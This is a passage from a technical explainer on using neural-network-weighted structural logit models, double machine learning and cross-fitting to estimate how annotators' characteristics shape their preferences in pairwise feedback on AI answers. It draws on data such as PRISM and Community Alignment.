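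Analysts therefore select a few interactions using prior knowledge and statistical tests. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, object that nobody can test every possible specification and that the true one may not be among the candidates. Their alternative, TasteNet-MNL, closely resembles Farrell and colleagues' method in using a neural network to turn a traveller's characteristics into weights for a logit. Analysts can set some weights by hand and constrain others, for instance so that a higher price never makes an option more attractive. On synthetic data with nonlinear tastes, TasteNet-MNL predicted as accurately as the true model, while logits with the wrong utility function produced large errors in the estimated parameters.

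Interaction terms are hard to outperform when the analyst chooses the right ones. *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models* (Hetzenecker and Osterhaus, 2024) tests Farrell and colleagues' method on simulated choices between car, train and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground train. The simulations were based on a real survey of Swiss travellers, and the true weights depended on characteristics such as age, income and who paid for the ticket. The weight on cost, for example, was −6 plus adjustments for income and who paid. The table gives the average error in the estimated mean weight over 1,000 simulations. The small sample had about 6,800 choices, and the large one came from 50,000 simulated travellers.

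| Model | Cost, small sample | Cost, large sample | Time, small sample | Time, large sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights for everyone | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Correct interaction terms | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.17 | −0.02 |

With more data, the network came close to the correct answer, but the model that ignored differences between people barely improved. The logit with the correct interactions was accurate even in the small sample, but it had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers knew which interactions to include from having generated the data.

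Hetzenecker and Osterhaus also analysed 9,036 real choices from the survey, for which the correct interactions are unknown. On held-out choices, a logit with linear interactions gave the traveller's actual choice an average probability of 46% (geometric mean), compared with 50% for the network. The network's figure fell to 47% when they split the data to get valid standard errors, because each network then trained on less than half of the training choices. They also treated each traveller's nine choices as if they came from nine different people, so the same person's choices may have ended up in both the training and the test data, which would favour the more flexible model.

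The network predicted better but estimated the average weights much less precisely. The standard error of the average cost weight was 0.061 with linear interactions and 0.954 with the split networks, about 16 times as large. None of the network's three average weights, for cost, time and frequency of service, differed significantly from zero. The flexibility was also less useful for cost, where the network and a logit with linear interactions found similar variation between travellers, than for time and frequency, where they differed more.

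Instead of a neural network, an analyst can replace the fixed weights in a logit with splines, which join short polynomial curves together, or with the lasso, which selects from a long list of candidate terms. Both keep the logit's formula for everyone. But Farrell and colleagues point out that classical methods such as splines often fail with more than a couple of characteristics, and that the lasso can select only from terms the analyst has listed in advance.

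Local forests instead estimate the weights of a 60-year-old graduate by fitting the model mainly to data from people whom the trees group with her. They estimate the parameters of a model such as the logit, unlike the forest in the loan example, which failed because it predicted choices directly. Farrell and colleagues say the local forests of Athey, Tibshirani and Wager are probably the closest substitute for their networks, and they don't claim that their own method is formally optimal. In their simulation with 5,000 observations and one characteristic, the forests did almost as well as the networks. The forests' 95% confidence intervals for an average effect were about 7% wider, and both methods' intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Networks have an advantage when the characteristics include text or images, such as an annotator's written description of her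 values.

A network is worth using when there are many annotators with several recorded characteristics, which might matter in combinations that nobody can list beforehand. If developers know only three yes-or-no facts about each annotator, there are eight types of people, and a separate logit for each type is already as flexible as the data allow. Having few relevant choices is another reason to use a simpler model. Farrell and colleagues themselves used fixed parameters to model loan defaults, because 280 defaults were too few to estimate how people differed.

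### What if the structure is wrong?

Making the weights flexible doesn't correct a mistake in the formula that uses them. In a logit with three travel options, a slower car journey raises the chances of the other two by the same percentage. On the Swiss data, the network version predicted that a 1% increase in car travel time would raise the chances of both train and Swissmetro by about 0.6%. A nested logit, which allows car and train to be closer substitutes, predicted increases of 1.1% for the train and 0.4% for Swissmetro. The network could not have produced that difference at a given set of weights, whatever function of the travellers' characteristics it used.

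A wrong utility formula could even make annotators appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose every annotator's ideal answer is 300 words long, but the model assumes that utility rises or falls steadily with length. Younger annotators happen to compare answers of 100 and 200 words and choose the longer ones. Older annotators compare answers of 400 and 500 words and choose the shorter ones. The structural logit would then have a positive length coefficient for younger annotators and a negative one for older annotators, although their tastes are identical. Assigning pairs at random would remove this false difference, but a steady effect of length would still misdescribe everyone's taste.

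Farrell and colleagues agree that misspecification can be a concern and say that its seriousness varies from case to case. They argue that decisions need structure, so analysts have to balance that need against the risk of misspecification, and that the structure should come from economic theory because data usually can't reveal it. This is convincing for loans, where theory gives good reason to expect less demand at higher prices. Nobody has a comparable theory of how accuracy, tone and length combine to make a good answer, so developers who use this method on AI feedback would be relying on assumptions with much less support.

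Farrell and colleagues suggest that their theory could help build a formal test of the structured model against a completely flexible function of characteristics and features, but they leave this to future research. Until then, developers can make a rougher check by training an unstructured network on the same comparisons and testing both models on annotators left out of the training data. This resembles measuring what *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* calls completeness, the share of the explainable variation that a model captures. If the unstructured network predicts much better, the formula is probably missing something, such as an ideal length. If the two predict about equally well, that is weaker evidence that the formula is right, because Farrell and colleagues' loan models also agreed at the rates in the data but differed beyond them.

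## How could the model be fitted to pairwise feedback on AI answers?

In the loan study by Farrell and colleagues, the feature that mattered was the interest rate, which is already a number. An AI answer is a text, so developers have to turn it into numbers before a logit can put weights on them. Their choice of features limits the disagreement they can find, because annotators in the model can differ only in how they weigh the features on the list. For a pair of answers to the same prompt, the structural logit is

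P(A preferred to B) = σ( θ(z) · [φ(A) − φ(B)] )

Here φ(A) lists the features of answer A, such as its length, caution and warmth, and z lists the characteristics of the annotator who compares A with B.

### Fitting it step by step

Developers start by measuring the features. A program can count words, but a language model or a trained classifier would usually judge caution and warmth. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) scored answers this way on 84 features, for PRISM and for an English-language part of Community Alignment, a larger public dataset from Meta. The features include nine measures of length and complexity, 28 of emotion and sentiment, four of politeness and three of sycophancy, meaning how far an answer goes along with the user's view.

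Errors in these scores can create false disagreement. If a classifier recognises warmth less reliably in Hindi than in English, the estimated weight on warmth will be smaller for annotators who read Hindi, even if they like warmth just as much.

Annotators may also favour an answer because of where it appears on the screen. Developers can allow for this by adding a position term:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( α·s + θ(z) · [φ(A) − φ(B)] )

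where s is 1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. If annotators pick the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, α is about 0.41. With a random order, leaving this term out does little harm: it lowers the slope of the choice curve at its centre from 0.25 to 0.24. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), which uses a language model as the judge, likewise finds that random ordering makes the estimated scores almost insensitive to the position coefficient. But if the longer answer always came first, the data could not separate a taste for length from a habit of picking the first answer.

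*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) compares its model of a language model's choices with a benchmark that uses only the order of presentation. The same check would be useful for annotator feedback, because if order alone predicted annotators' choices nearly as well as the features did, the fitted weights would be of little use.

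As in any logit, the utilities need no constant and the noise has a fixed scale. But the features need comparable units, because the weight on length is a hundred times smaller when length is counted in words than in hundreds of words. Developers can divide each feature by its standard deviation, using the same standard deviation for all annotators. If they used a separate one for each group, a group that saw half as much variation in length would get half the weight on length even with the same taste. Prompt features, such as topic, are the same for both answers and cancel out. Developers can still let topic change the weight on caution by adding the product of the two as a feature.

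Training then adjusts the neural network behind θ(z) to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Some interfaces collect more than a simple pair. Annotators in Community Alignment choose the best of four answers, and Verhoeven and colleagues split each choice into three pairs, so that 45,800 choices became 137,000 pairs. Those three pairs come from a single decision, so treating them as separate evidence makes the data look richer than they are. A random-utility model can use the whole choice at once:

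P(A chosen) = e^(θ(z)·φ(A)) / Σₖ e^(θ(z)·φ(k)), where k runs over all the answers on offer.

Developers should test the fitted model on annotators it has not seen. *PEBS* (2026) gives a baseline for PRISM. Its pooled seven-billion-parameter reward model correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 participants left out of training. Random guessing would get 50%, so the pooled model still misses much of what determines a choice, though some of that will be noise.

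Finally, developers enter a set of annotator characteristics, z, into the fitted model to get the weights. With weights of 0.8 on detail and 0.4 on caution, one extra unit of detail makes up for losing two units of caution. To see how the weights vary with age, developers can change the age in z and keep the other characteristics fixed. Comparing the average weights of older and younger annotators would also pick up the effects of other differences between them, such as education.

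### Named features or embeddings

People can interpret weights on named features. For example, if the weight on caution falls with annotators' age, a developer knows what to look for in the answers. But any list of features is incomplete. Verhoeven and colleagues used their 84 features, together with facts about the annotators, conversations and language models, to predict how well reward models would do on unseen pairs. These explained 52% of the variation in performance in PRISM and 38% in Community Alignment. The strongest predictor in PRISM was which language model wrote the answer, probably because models have habits of style that the list leaves out.

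Leaving out a feature can distort the weights on the others. Suppose warm answers tend to come from a model that is also more accurate, and accuracy isn't one of the features. The weight on warmth will then partly reflect a taste for accuracy. If graduates care more about accuracy, they will seem to care more about warmth.

Ordinary reward models avoid lists by using an embedding, the internal numbers that a language model computes for a text. An embedding retains much of what a short list drops, so it usually predicts better, but its separate weights mean little. If developers multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix R and adjust the weights to match, no prediction changes:

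(R⁻ᵀθ) · (Rφ) = θ · φ

The weight on the seventeenth number could therefore go from positive to negative without any change in what annotators like. Developers could still learn from such a model's predictions. For instance, they could rewrite an answer to be more cautious and compare how often the model predicts different kinds of annotators would choose the new version.

A middle option is to use a sparse autoencoder, which turns an embedding into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a reward model on such a list and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to describe each feature from the texts that activate it. One feature covers privacy, respect and responsible communication, and another structured content such as calculations and programming. The list has more than 60,000 features, too many for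 people to interpret by hand, so its readability depends on how good GPT-4o's descriptions are.

Annotators' written explanations could supply a shorter list of features. In the Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* uses a language model to group differently worded reasons into shared features, and a choice model to estimate how each item scores on them. A language model also generated the reasons in that work, but the method should apply to people's explanations too.

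Embeddings also bring a problem of size. With 20 annotator characteristics and 4,096 features, a model in which each weight is a linear function of the characteristics has 81,920 parameters. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, reduce this number by assuming that people differ in only a few ways. They write the reward as zᵀΘφ, where Θ is a matrix with a row for each characteristic and a column for each feature, and limit its rank to a small number r. The reward then becomes a sum of r products:

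reward = Σₖ dₖ · (uₖ·z) · (vₖ·φ), for k = 1 to r

Each uₖ turns the annotator's characteristics into one score, perhaps a liking for simple explanations. The matching vₖ turns the answer's features into another score, perhaps how simple the explanation is. With r = 3, the model needs only about 12,300 parameters. Lee and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward a language model loses because the estimates are imperfect. The bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so the restriction would make it about 2.6 times smaller in this example. However, the estimates then leave out any disagreement outside the r shared directions.

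The experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold. One test used PersonalLLM, a benchmark with eight answers to each prompt, with the scores of ten reward models as features. User characteristics were drawn at random, and choices were simulated from a low-rank model. We don't yet know whether real annotators differ in only a few directions. A neural network could also replace the linear score uₖ·z with a flexible one, which would make the model a low-rank structural logit.

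### An example with detail and caution

Suppose half the annotators like both detail and caution, with weights of (1, 1). The other half like detail just as much but dislike caution, with weights of (1, −1). Annotators see four kinds of pair equally often. The table gives the chance that they choose answer A in each case.

| How A differs from B | Annotators who like caution | Annotators who dislike caution | Everyone | Pooled model |
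|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit more detail | 73% | 73% | 73% | 70% |
| One unit more caution | 73% | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| One unit more of both | 88% | 50% | 69% | 70% |
| One unit more detail, one less caution | 50% | 88% | 69% | 70% |

The pooled model fits best with weights of 0.87 on detail and 0 on caution. Its predictions are within about three percentage points of the overall percentages, so a developer who checked only those would see little wrong. But the zero weight wrongly suggests that annotators don't care about caution, when all of them do. The model also slightly underestimates the weight on detail, which is the same for every annotator.

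If the records contain a characteristic that cleanly separates the two groups, which is rare in practice, the structural logit recovers their weights exactly, given enough data. Among annotators who like caution, 73.1% choose the more cautious answer, so their weight on caution is log(0.731/0.269) = 1. Among those who dislike it, 26.9% do, so their weight is log(0.269/0.731) = −1. Both groups have a weight of 1 on detail.

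### Every kind of annotator needs varied answers

The calculation works only because both groups saw pairs that differed in caution. As in the earlier example with accuracy and brevity, the flexible model needs enough variation in the answers that each type of annotator compares.

The average of [φ(A) − φ(B)][φ(A) − φ(B)]ᵀ over the answer pairs seen by annotators of type z must be invertible. This means no nonzero linear combination of features can have the same value for both answers in every pair those annotators see.

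Lee and colleagues need somewhat less, because in a linear model one group's choices help determine another group's weights. They show that their condition holds if annotators' characteristics and the feature differences between paired answers each vary enough and are independent. Developers can make them independent by assigning pairs to annotators at random.

Precision also depends on which pairs annotators see. In their survey, Liu, Shi and Sun give the information that one comparison adds about the weights as

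P(1 − P) · [φ(A) − φ(B)][φ(A) − φ(B)]ᵀ

where P is the chance of choosing A. The best pairs therefore differ a lot in their features without making the choice a foregone conclusion. A very cautious answer next to a very blunt one may add little for annotators who nearly always choose the same way.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links feedback to unusually detailed records about the people who gave it. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries, and 1,396 of them then talked to some of 21 language models. They held 8,011 conversations and gave 68,371 ratings. Community Alignment has more annotators and many more choices, but covers only the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

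| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Rounds of comparison | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median rounds per annotator | 19 | 67 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Opening prompts | Written by the annotators | Partly shared, partly written by the annotators |
| Characteristics | Age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence, use of AI, stated preferences, a description of personal values | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, politics, country |

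Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so the answers they saw are not independent of their characteristics. PRISM sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that some groups raised certain topics more often than others.

Ignoring the topic of a question can make annotators with identical tastes appear to disagree. Suppose everyone wants caution in medical answers, with a weight of 1, and dislikes it in recipes, with a weight of −1. Older annotators ask about medicine 80% of the time and about recipes 20% of the time, while younger annotators do the reverse. If the model ignores topic and is fitted to pairs that differ only in caution, the estimated weight on caution will be about 0.57 for older annotators and −0.57 for younger ones.

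In this example, the problem is solved by adding a feature equal to the product of caution and a medical-topic indicator. Both age groups then get a weight of −1 on caution and 2 on the product. This works only if some younger people ask about medicine and some older people ask about recipes. PRISM has this overlap, since people of varied backgrounds wrote prompts on every topic. But two people can ask about abortion in ways that draw very different answers, and a topic label won't capture that.

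Prompts that people write themselves also help a pooled model adapt to them without records about them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, note that users' preferences vary partly with what they ask. This may help explain why, in their experiment with 530 returning PRISM participants, language models tuned to each participant's earlier feedback did only slightly better than a model tuned on everyone's.

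Some differences between answers are rare in PRISM, regardless of who writes the prompts. The researchers told the models to keep answers within 50 words, so the data contain little evidence about tastes for length. After the opening turn, both answers come from the model that the participant rated highest, which makes them more alike. The opening turn is more useful because its answers come from up to four models.

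Even those opening answers can be too similar. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and answers and replaced the participants with an automatic judge that always picked the answer closer to one chosen value, such as tradition or self-expression. Language models trained on the judge's choices hardly moved towards that value. The team then replaced the answers with sets that a single model had written to represent diverse values. Models fine-tuned on choices from these sets beat their original versions in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from about half.

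The likely reason is that the answers differed too little. On a separate set of everyday prompts, only 15% of sets of four answers included one reflecting traditional values under ordinary sampling, compared with 60% when a model wrote the set to be diverse. The experiment tested trained language models rather than a fitted logit, but a logit would also have had few contrasts from which to estimate the weight.

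Each opening turn in Community Alignment has three answers written to be diverse and one default answer. At least ten annotators judged the answers to each of 2,582 shared prompts, so developers can compare different people's choices from the same set. These turns come closest to the independence the model requires. Annotators wrote their own prompts from the second turn on, which creates the same problem as in PRISM.

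The way researchers recruit annotators can also make it hard to tell why their preferences differ. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from Community Alignment annotators with no more than secondary education. Nearly all of these annotators came from a second recruitment wave, which Zhang's team had added to include more people with less education. If θ(z) varied with education in these data, the cause might be schooling or something about the second wave, and the data would include few people who could help separate the two.

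### Different tastes or noisier choices?

If the fitted model gives graduates weights of (1, 1) on detail and caution and non-graduates (0.5, 0.5), the non-graduates may just choose more noisily, like the hurried annotator described earlier, or they may be a mixture of people with conflicting tastes.

Annotators with weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1) must differ in taste, provided that the features are right, because extra noise cannot reverse the sign of just one weight.

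Some models for AI feedback rule out differences in taste from the start. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one reward r and that characteristics affect only reliability, s(z):

P(A preferred to B) = σ( s(z) · [r(A) − r(B)] )

The function s(z) is a known function of the characteristics plus a weighted sum of other functions of them. The known part sets the scale of s. Without it, doubling s and halving r would leave every prediction unchanged. Training alternates between improving r with s fixed and improving s with r fixed. A negative s describes someone who tends to pick the answer with the lower r. If r and s are both linear, this is the rank-one case of the model by Lee and colleagues, in which every annotator's weights are a multiple of one shared list.

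This assumption suits questions with a right answer that some annotators know better than others. It fails badly in the example with detail and caution. If each group can have any reliability, one best fit sets the shared reward's weights to (1, 1) and the reliability of annotators who dislike caution to zero. Another, equally good, sets the weights to (1, −1) and the reliability of those who like caution to zero. Either way, half the annotators appear to be guessing, although they are just as consistent as the other half. A developer who discarded the "unreliable" feedback would remove one side of the disagreement.

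Reliability can also depend on the subject, since a good judge of code may be a poor judge of poetry. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) lets each annotator's reliability vary with the type of prompt, and uses the model to decide which comparisons to collect and whom to ask. In this model, too, all annotators share the same underlying reward.

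### The closest existing models

As of December 2026, no one had published an application of the structural logit to AI feedback. The model by Lee and colleagues is the closest in form, because an annotator's characteristics change the weights on an answer's features. But those weights are linear in the characteristics, so developers would see an effect of age that begins at 40 only if they had added a suitable term by hand. The method is also designed to choose good answers for users, so its weights don't have to be interpretable.

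Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, come closer with human participants. They asked 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to talk to two AI models at once and choose between them. Their statistical model gives each of 28 AI models a general score and adds separate adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Apart from its treatment of ties, this is a structural logit whose only features are the names of the AI models. It shows, for example, that Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over, but it can't show which qualities of the answers caused the drop.

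Several other models let preferences vary between people without using their characteristics. *MixDPO* (2026) uses the mixed logit in preference optimisation but does not relate people's weights to their age or country. *PEBS* corrects a pooled reward model's scores for each annotator using that annotator's own ratings, so it cannot tailor the scores to a new person when developers know only her age and country.

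*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) trains a linear text classifier related to the structural logit. Its inputs are products of word frequencies and annotator characteristics such as religion, education and politics, so the same word can have a different weight for different people. But the classifier predicts labels for single texts, and its weights don't describe how people trade one quality of an answer against another.

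Developers could first try fitting the model to opening turns on shared prompts from Community Alignment, using the 84 features of Verhoeven and colleagues. But the balanced English-language part that Verhoeven's team scored contains only about 770 annotators, a small sample for learning how dozens of weights depend on age, education and politics together.

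## How can a real difference between groups be told from noise?

Suppose a developer fits the structural logit to those 770 annotators and finds an average weight on caution of 0.4 among people over 50 and 0.1 among younger people. The gap of 0.3 may be real, but the network would have produced some gap even if age made no difference. For example, suppose everyone's true weight on caution is zero, and each person in two groups of 200 makes one comparison between answers that differ by one unit of caution. By chance, one group picks the cautious answer more often. Each group's estimated weight has a standard error of 0.14, so the two estimates will differ by 0.16 on average.

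A flexible model has many chances to find such gaps. If a developer tests 20 unrelated yes-or-no characteristics and none of them matters, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will show a gap significant at the 5% level. A network can also combine characteristics, which gives it far more than 20 chances.

Training can also cause the opposite error, hiding a real difference between groups. Developers often stop training early or penalise large weights to keep the network from memorising the data, and both practices pull the groups' estimates together. The convergence theorem doesn't provide a margin of error for either error, because its bound contains an unknown constant. Farrell and colleagues therefore build confidence intervals for averages over many people, which are easier to estimate precisely than the weights of one type of annotator.

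### Choosing what to measure

The analyst first picks a function H of the weights and defines the target as its average:

μ = E[H(z, θ(z))]

The simplest choice for H is the weight on caution. The gap between the groups is then the mean weight among annotators older than 50 minus the mean among younger annotators. H can also be the predicted chance of choosing an answer that is one unit more cautious, which is easier to explain to people who don't work with logits.

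If one group may simply choose more noisily than the other, it is safer to compare the groups on a ratio, such as the weight on caution divided by the weight on detail. This ratio has the same form as willingness to pay, one of Farrell and colleagues' examples, but it becomes erratic if the weight on detail is close to zero.

Developers may most want to know the share of answer pairs on which two groups disagree, but this target breaks the rules. The theory requires H to have three continuous derivatives, and a count of disagreements jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as one group's utility gap changes sign. A smoothed version avoids the jump. If u₁ and u₂ are the utility gaps that the two groups' mean weights imply for a pair, the developer can average

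D = s₁(1 − s₂) + s₂(1 − s₁), where s₁ = σ(u₁/h) and s₂ = σ(u₂/h)

over all pairs. With h = 1, D is the chance that two people with these utilities choose differently, which is mostly noise when preferences are weak. It is 0.501 for gaps of 0.1 and −0.1, and 0.499 if both gaps are 0.1. With h = 0.1, the two values are 0.61 and 0.39. A smaller h comes closer to the original count, but D then reacts more strongly to small errors in the weights and the confidence interval widens. The developer should fix h before looking at the results.

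### The influence function

The obvious way to estimate the target is to average H over the fitted weights. This "plug-in" estimate inherits the network's errors, so Farrell and colleagues add a correction to each observation:

ψ = H(z, θ(z)) − H_θ · Λ(z)⁻¹ · ℓ_θ

The average of ψ is the corrected estimate of μ. The difference ψ − μ is the influence function, which describes how much each observation moves the estimate.

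For a comparison between two answers with feature difference t, the last term is the gradient from training:

ℓ_θ = (σ(θ(z)·t) − y)·t

This is the prediction error multiplied by the feature difference. If the weights are right, it averages to zero for every type of annotator.

The middle term is the average information that comparisons by annotators of type z provide about their weights:

Λ(z) = E[P(1 − P)·t·tᵀ | z], where P = σ(θ(z)·t)

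Multiplying by its inverse converts an error in predicted choices into an error in weights. H_θ, the derivative of H with respect to the weights, selects the part of that error that affects the target. When the target is the mean weight on caution, H_θ is 1 for caution and 0 for every other feature.

Suppose a model's only feature is caution, and answer A is always one unit more cautious than answer B. The network gives 65-year-olds a weight of 0.5, so it predicts that they pick A 62% of the time, and Λ is about 0.235. If a 65-year-old picks A, ψ = 0.5 + 0.378/0.235 = 2.11. If they pick B, ψ = 0.5 − 0.622/0.235 = −2.15. Individual values of ψ are very noisy, but they average 0.5 if the 62% prediction is right.

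Suppose 65-year-olds pick A 70% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 0.85, but a penalty in training has pulled the estimate down to 0.5. The average of ψ is then 0.83, so the correction reduces the error from 0.35 to 0.02.

The error left after the correction depends on products and squares of the original errors, so moderate errors in the network have little effect. The theory still requires the typical errors in both θ(z) and Λ(z) to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). By the convergence theorem, θ(z) meets this condition when 2p > d_c, where p is the number of bounded derivatives the weights have and d_c is the number of continuous characteristics. With p = 2, the model can include at most three continuous characteristics, along with any fixed number of yes-or-no ones.

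The correction can also become very large. If a type of annotator picks A 99.3% of the time, Λ is only 0.0066 in the one-feature model, and a single choice of B changes ψ by about 150. The same problem arises if some annotators saw pairs that hardly differed in caution. Farrell and colleagues recommend inspecting the estimated Λ(z) to find where the data can't identify the weights. Random assignment of pairs makes Λ(z) easier to estimate, because every type of annotator faces the same mix of feature differences. The developer can then estimate Λ(z) by averaging P(1 − P)·t·tᵀ over the whole pool of pairs, using the fitted weights for type z.

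### Cross-fitting

A network that has trained on someone's choices fits them too closely, so its errors on those choices are too small to correct anything. Cross-fitting avoids this by calculating ψ only for data the network hasn't seen:

1. Divide the data at random into several parts, or folds.
2. Set one fold aside. Train θ(z) on half of the remaining data and estimate Λ(z) on the other half.
3. Calculate ψ for every comparison in the fold set aside.
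4. Repeat this for each fold, then average all the values of ψ.

The second step uses separate halves because, in a logit, Λ(z) depends on P and therefore on the fitted weights. If the observations are independent, the standard error is the standard deviation of ψ divided by √n, and the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Econometricians use the term "double machine learning" for this combination of a corrected score and sample splitting.

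The result depends partly on how the data are randomly split into folds. *ddml* (2023), which describes software for the method, recommends repeating the procedure with new random folds, and the software reports the median result by default. The paper also cites evidence that four or five folds work better than two.

Cross-fitting may change little in easy cases. In Farrell and colleagues' simulation of a simple linear model, 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time with or without it. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) likewise found no detectable shortfall without cross-fitting on IHDP, a common benchmark for causal inference. But methods valid without sample splitting exist for only a few machine learning tools, according to *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025). A developer who tries several network designs on messy feedback data is better off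 using cross-fitting.

### What the correction changed in the loan study

Farrell and colleagues applied this procedure with 20 folds to the South African loan offers. They first estimated the marginal effect of the interest rate, which is how fast the chance of applying changes as the rate rises. At the average rate of 8.4%, the estimate was −0.263, with a 95% interval from −0.354 to −0.173. A rate one percentage point higher would reduce applications by about 0.26 percentage points, from a base of about 6%. A simple model fitted to the same customers gave −0.25, well inside the interval, so allowing for differences between customers barely changed the average effect.

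They also report considerable variation between customers, based on a plot of the network's fitted effects. Those effects would spread out to some extent even if all customers reacted to price in the same way. The interval is for the average effect and doesn't test the spread. To support a claim that two kinds of customers differ, they would have needed an interval for the difference between the two kinds.

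The correction mattered more for profit. Farrell and colleagues calculated the best interest rate for each customer, then the expected profit from offering each one a one-dollar loan at that rate. The corrected estimate was 4.95 cents per customer, with an interval from 4.61 to 5.30. It fell outside the naive interval, which treats the fitted weights as exact. The paper attributes the discrepancy mainly to the curvature of the profit function, which turns small errors in the weights into large errors in profit. The smoothed measure of disagreement is also strongly curved when h is small, so the correction will probably matter there too.

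The correction is needed for claims about the annotators themselves, but not for calculations about a fitted model. Farrell and colleagues point out that a lender can treat its fitted network as fixed when calculating the profit from the rates it will actually set with that network. Similarly, a developer can directly calculate the average weight that a finished reward model gives to caution.

### Counting annotators instead of comparisons

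The loan data contain one decision per customer, whereas a typical annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. If she likes caution more than other people with the same records do, that preference will affect all 67, so they are not independent. Liu and colleagues derive confidence intervals for rewards when annotators differ in reliability, but they also assume independent comparisons, so their intervals would need adjusting for data like Community Alignment's.

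A simple remedy is to average each annotator's values of ψ and treat the averages as the data. With J annotators, the standard error is the standard deviation of these averages divided by √J. Averaging also stops the annotators who made the most comparisons from dominating the result.

The table compares the two calculations for one group's mean weight on caution, assuming a standard deviation of 2 for ψ from one choice to the next (about the value in the example with 65-year-olds) and a standard deviation of 1 across annotators' underlying averages.

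| Annotators in the group | Comparisons each | Standard error if comparisons were independent | Standard error by annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 | 0.051 | 0.110 |
| 100 | 67 | 0.027 | 0.103 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.100 |
| 400 | 19 | 0.026 | 0.055 |

Going from 19 to 1,000 comparisons per person hardly reduces the error, while quadrupling the number of annotators halves it. With two groups of 100 annotators who each make 67 comparisons, the wrong calculation would give a statistically significant gap about 60% of the time when no gap exists.

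For the developer with 770 annotators, the result depends on how many of them are over 50. If half are, the gap of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.07 under the same assumptions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If only 50 annotators are, the standard error is 0.15 and the gap is borderline. A claim about graduates over 50 in one country might rest on a dozen people, however many comparisons they made.

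All of an annotator's comparisons should also be in the same fold. PRISM records so much about its participants that many of them probably have a unique combination of characteristics. If one person's comparisons appear in both the training data and the held-out fold, the network can learn her personal habits and attribute them to her characteristics. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* keeps each unit's observations together when the data contain repeated observations, and *ddml* recommends assigning folds by cluster, which here means by annotator.

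*On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (2026), however, proves that ordinary random folds are enough for clustered data under its assumptions. Even if that holds for annotators, the standard errors still have to allow for dependence. Splitting by annotator has little downside and provides the predictions for unseen people that a developer needs anyway.

Shared prompts create a second kind of dependence. If the cautious answer to one prompt happens to be better written, that affects the choices of everyone who judged the prompt. *Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2019) handles this by splitting the data by both annotator and prompt. With five groups of annotators and five groups of prompts, there are 25 blocks, and the network for each block trains only on comparisons that share neither an annotator group nor a prompt group with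 it. That leaves 64% of the data for training. The dependence matters most when the groups being compared saw different prompts. If they judged the same prompts, a badly matched pair of answers shifts both groups' estimates in a similar way, so its effect largely cancels out of the gap between them.

### Testing the whole procedure

Farrell and colleagues warn that the normal approximation behind their intervals can be poor in some applications. Nobody has checked it for a structural logit on AI feedback, so a developer should first test it on simulated choices, where the true gap is known. The simulation can keep the real annotators' records and the pairs they saw, and draw new choices from a θ(z) that the developer makes up. Each simulated annotator also needs a personal deviation from the weights that θ(z) predicts, or the test will be too easy. One version should give everyone the same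 average weights whatever their characteristics, and another might let the weight on caution fall from age 40. If the approximation is good, about 475 of the 95% intervals from 500 simulations should contain the true gap.

The developer can run a placebo test on the real data by shuffling characteristics among annotators. Each annotator keeps all her choices but receives someone else's age, education and other characteristics, and the developer refits the model. Any gap that appears must be due to chance. If 3 out of 200 shuffles produce a gap at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.02. The developer must assign the shuffled characteristics once per annotator, not separately for each comparison, because otherwise one annotator's choices would scatter across groups and the placebo gaps would be too small.

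The shuffles can also correct for testing many features. With 84 features and a single division by age, about four gaps would appear significant by chance. The developer can record the largest gap in each shuffle, measured in standard errors, and check whether the largest gap in the real data exceeds nearly all of them.

A gap that passes the shuffling test is associated with the recorded characteristics, but it may not be a difference in taste. In PRISM, older and younger people may have written different prompts. Shuffling their records breaks the link between age and prompts as well as any link between age and taste, so either could produce the gap. In Community Alignment, education is confounded with the second wave of recruitment. Shuffling only within each country and wave would keep a difference between waves from being mistaken for an effect of education.

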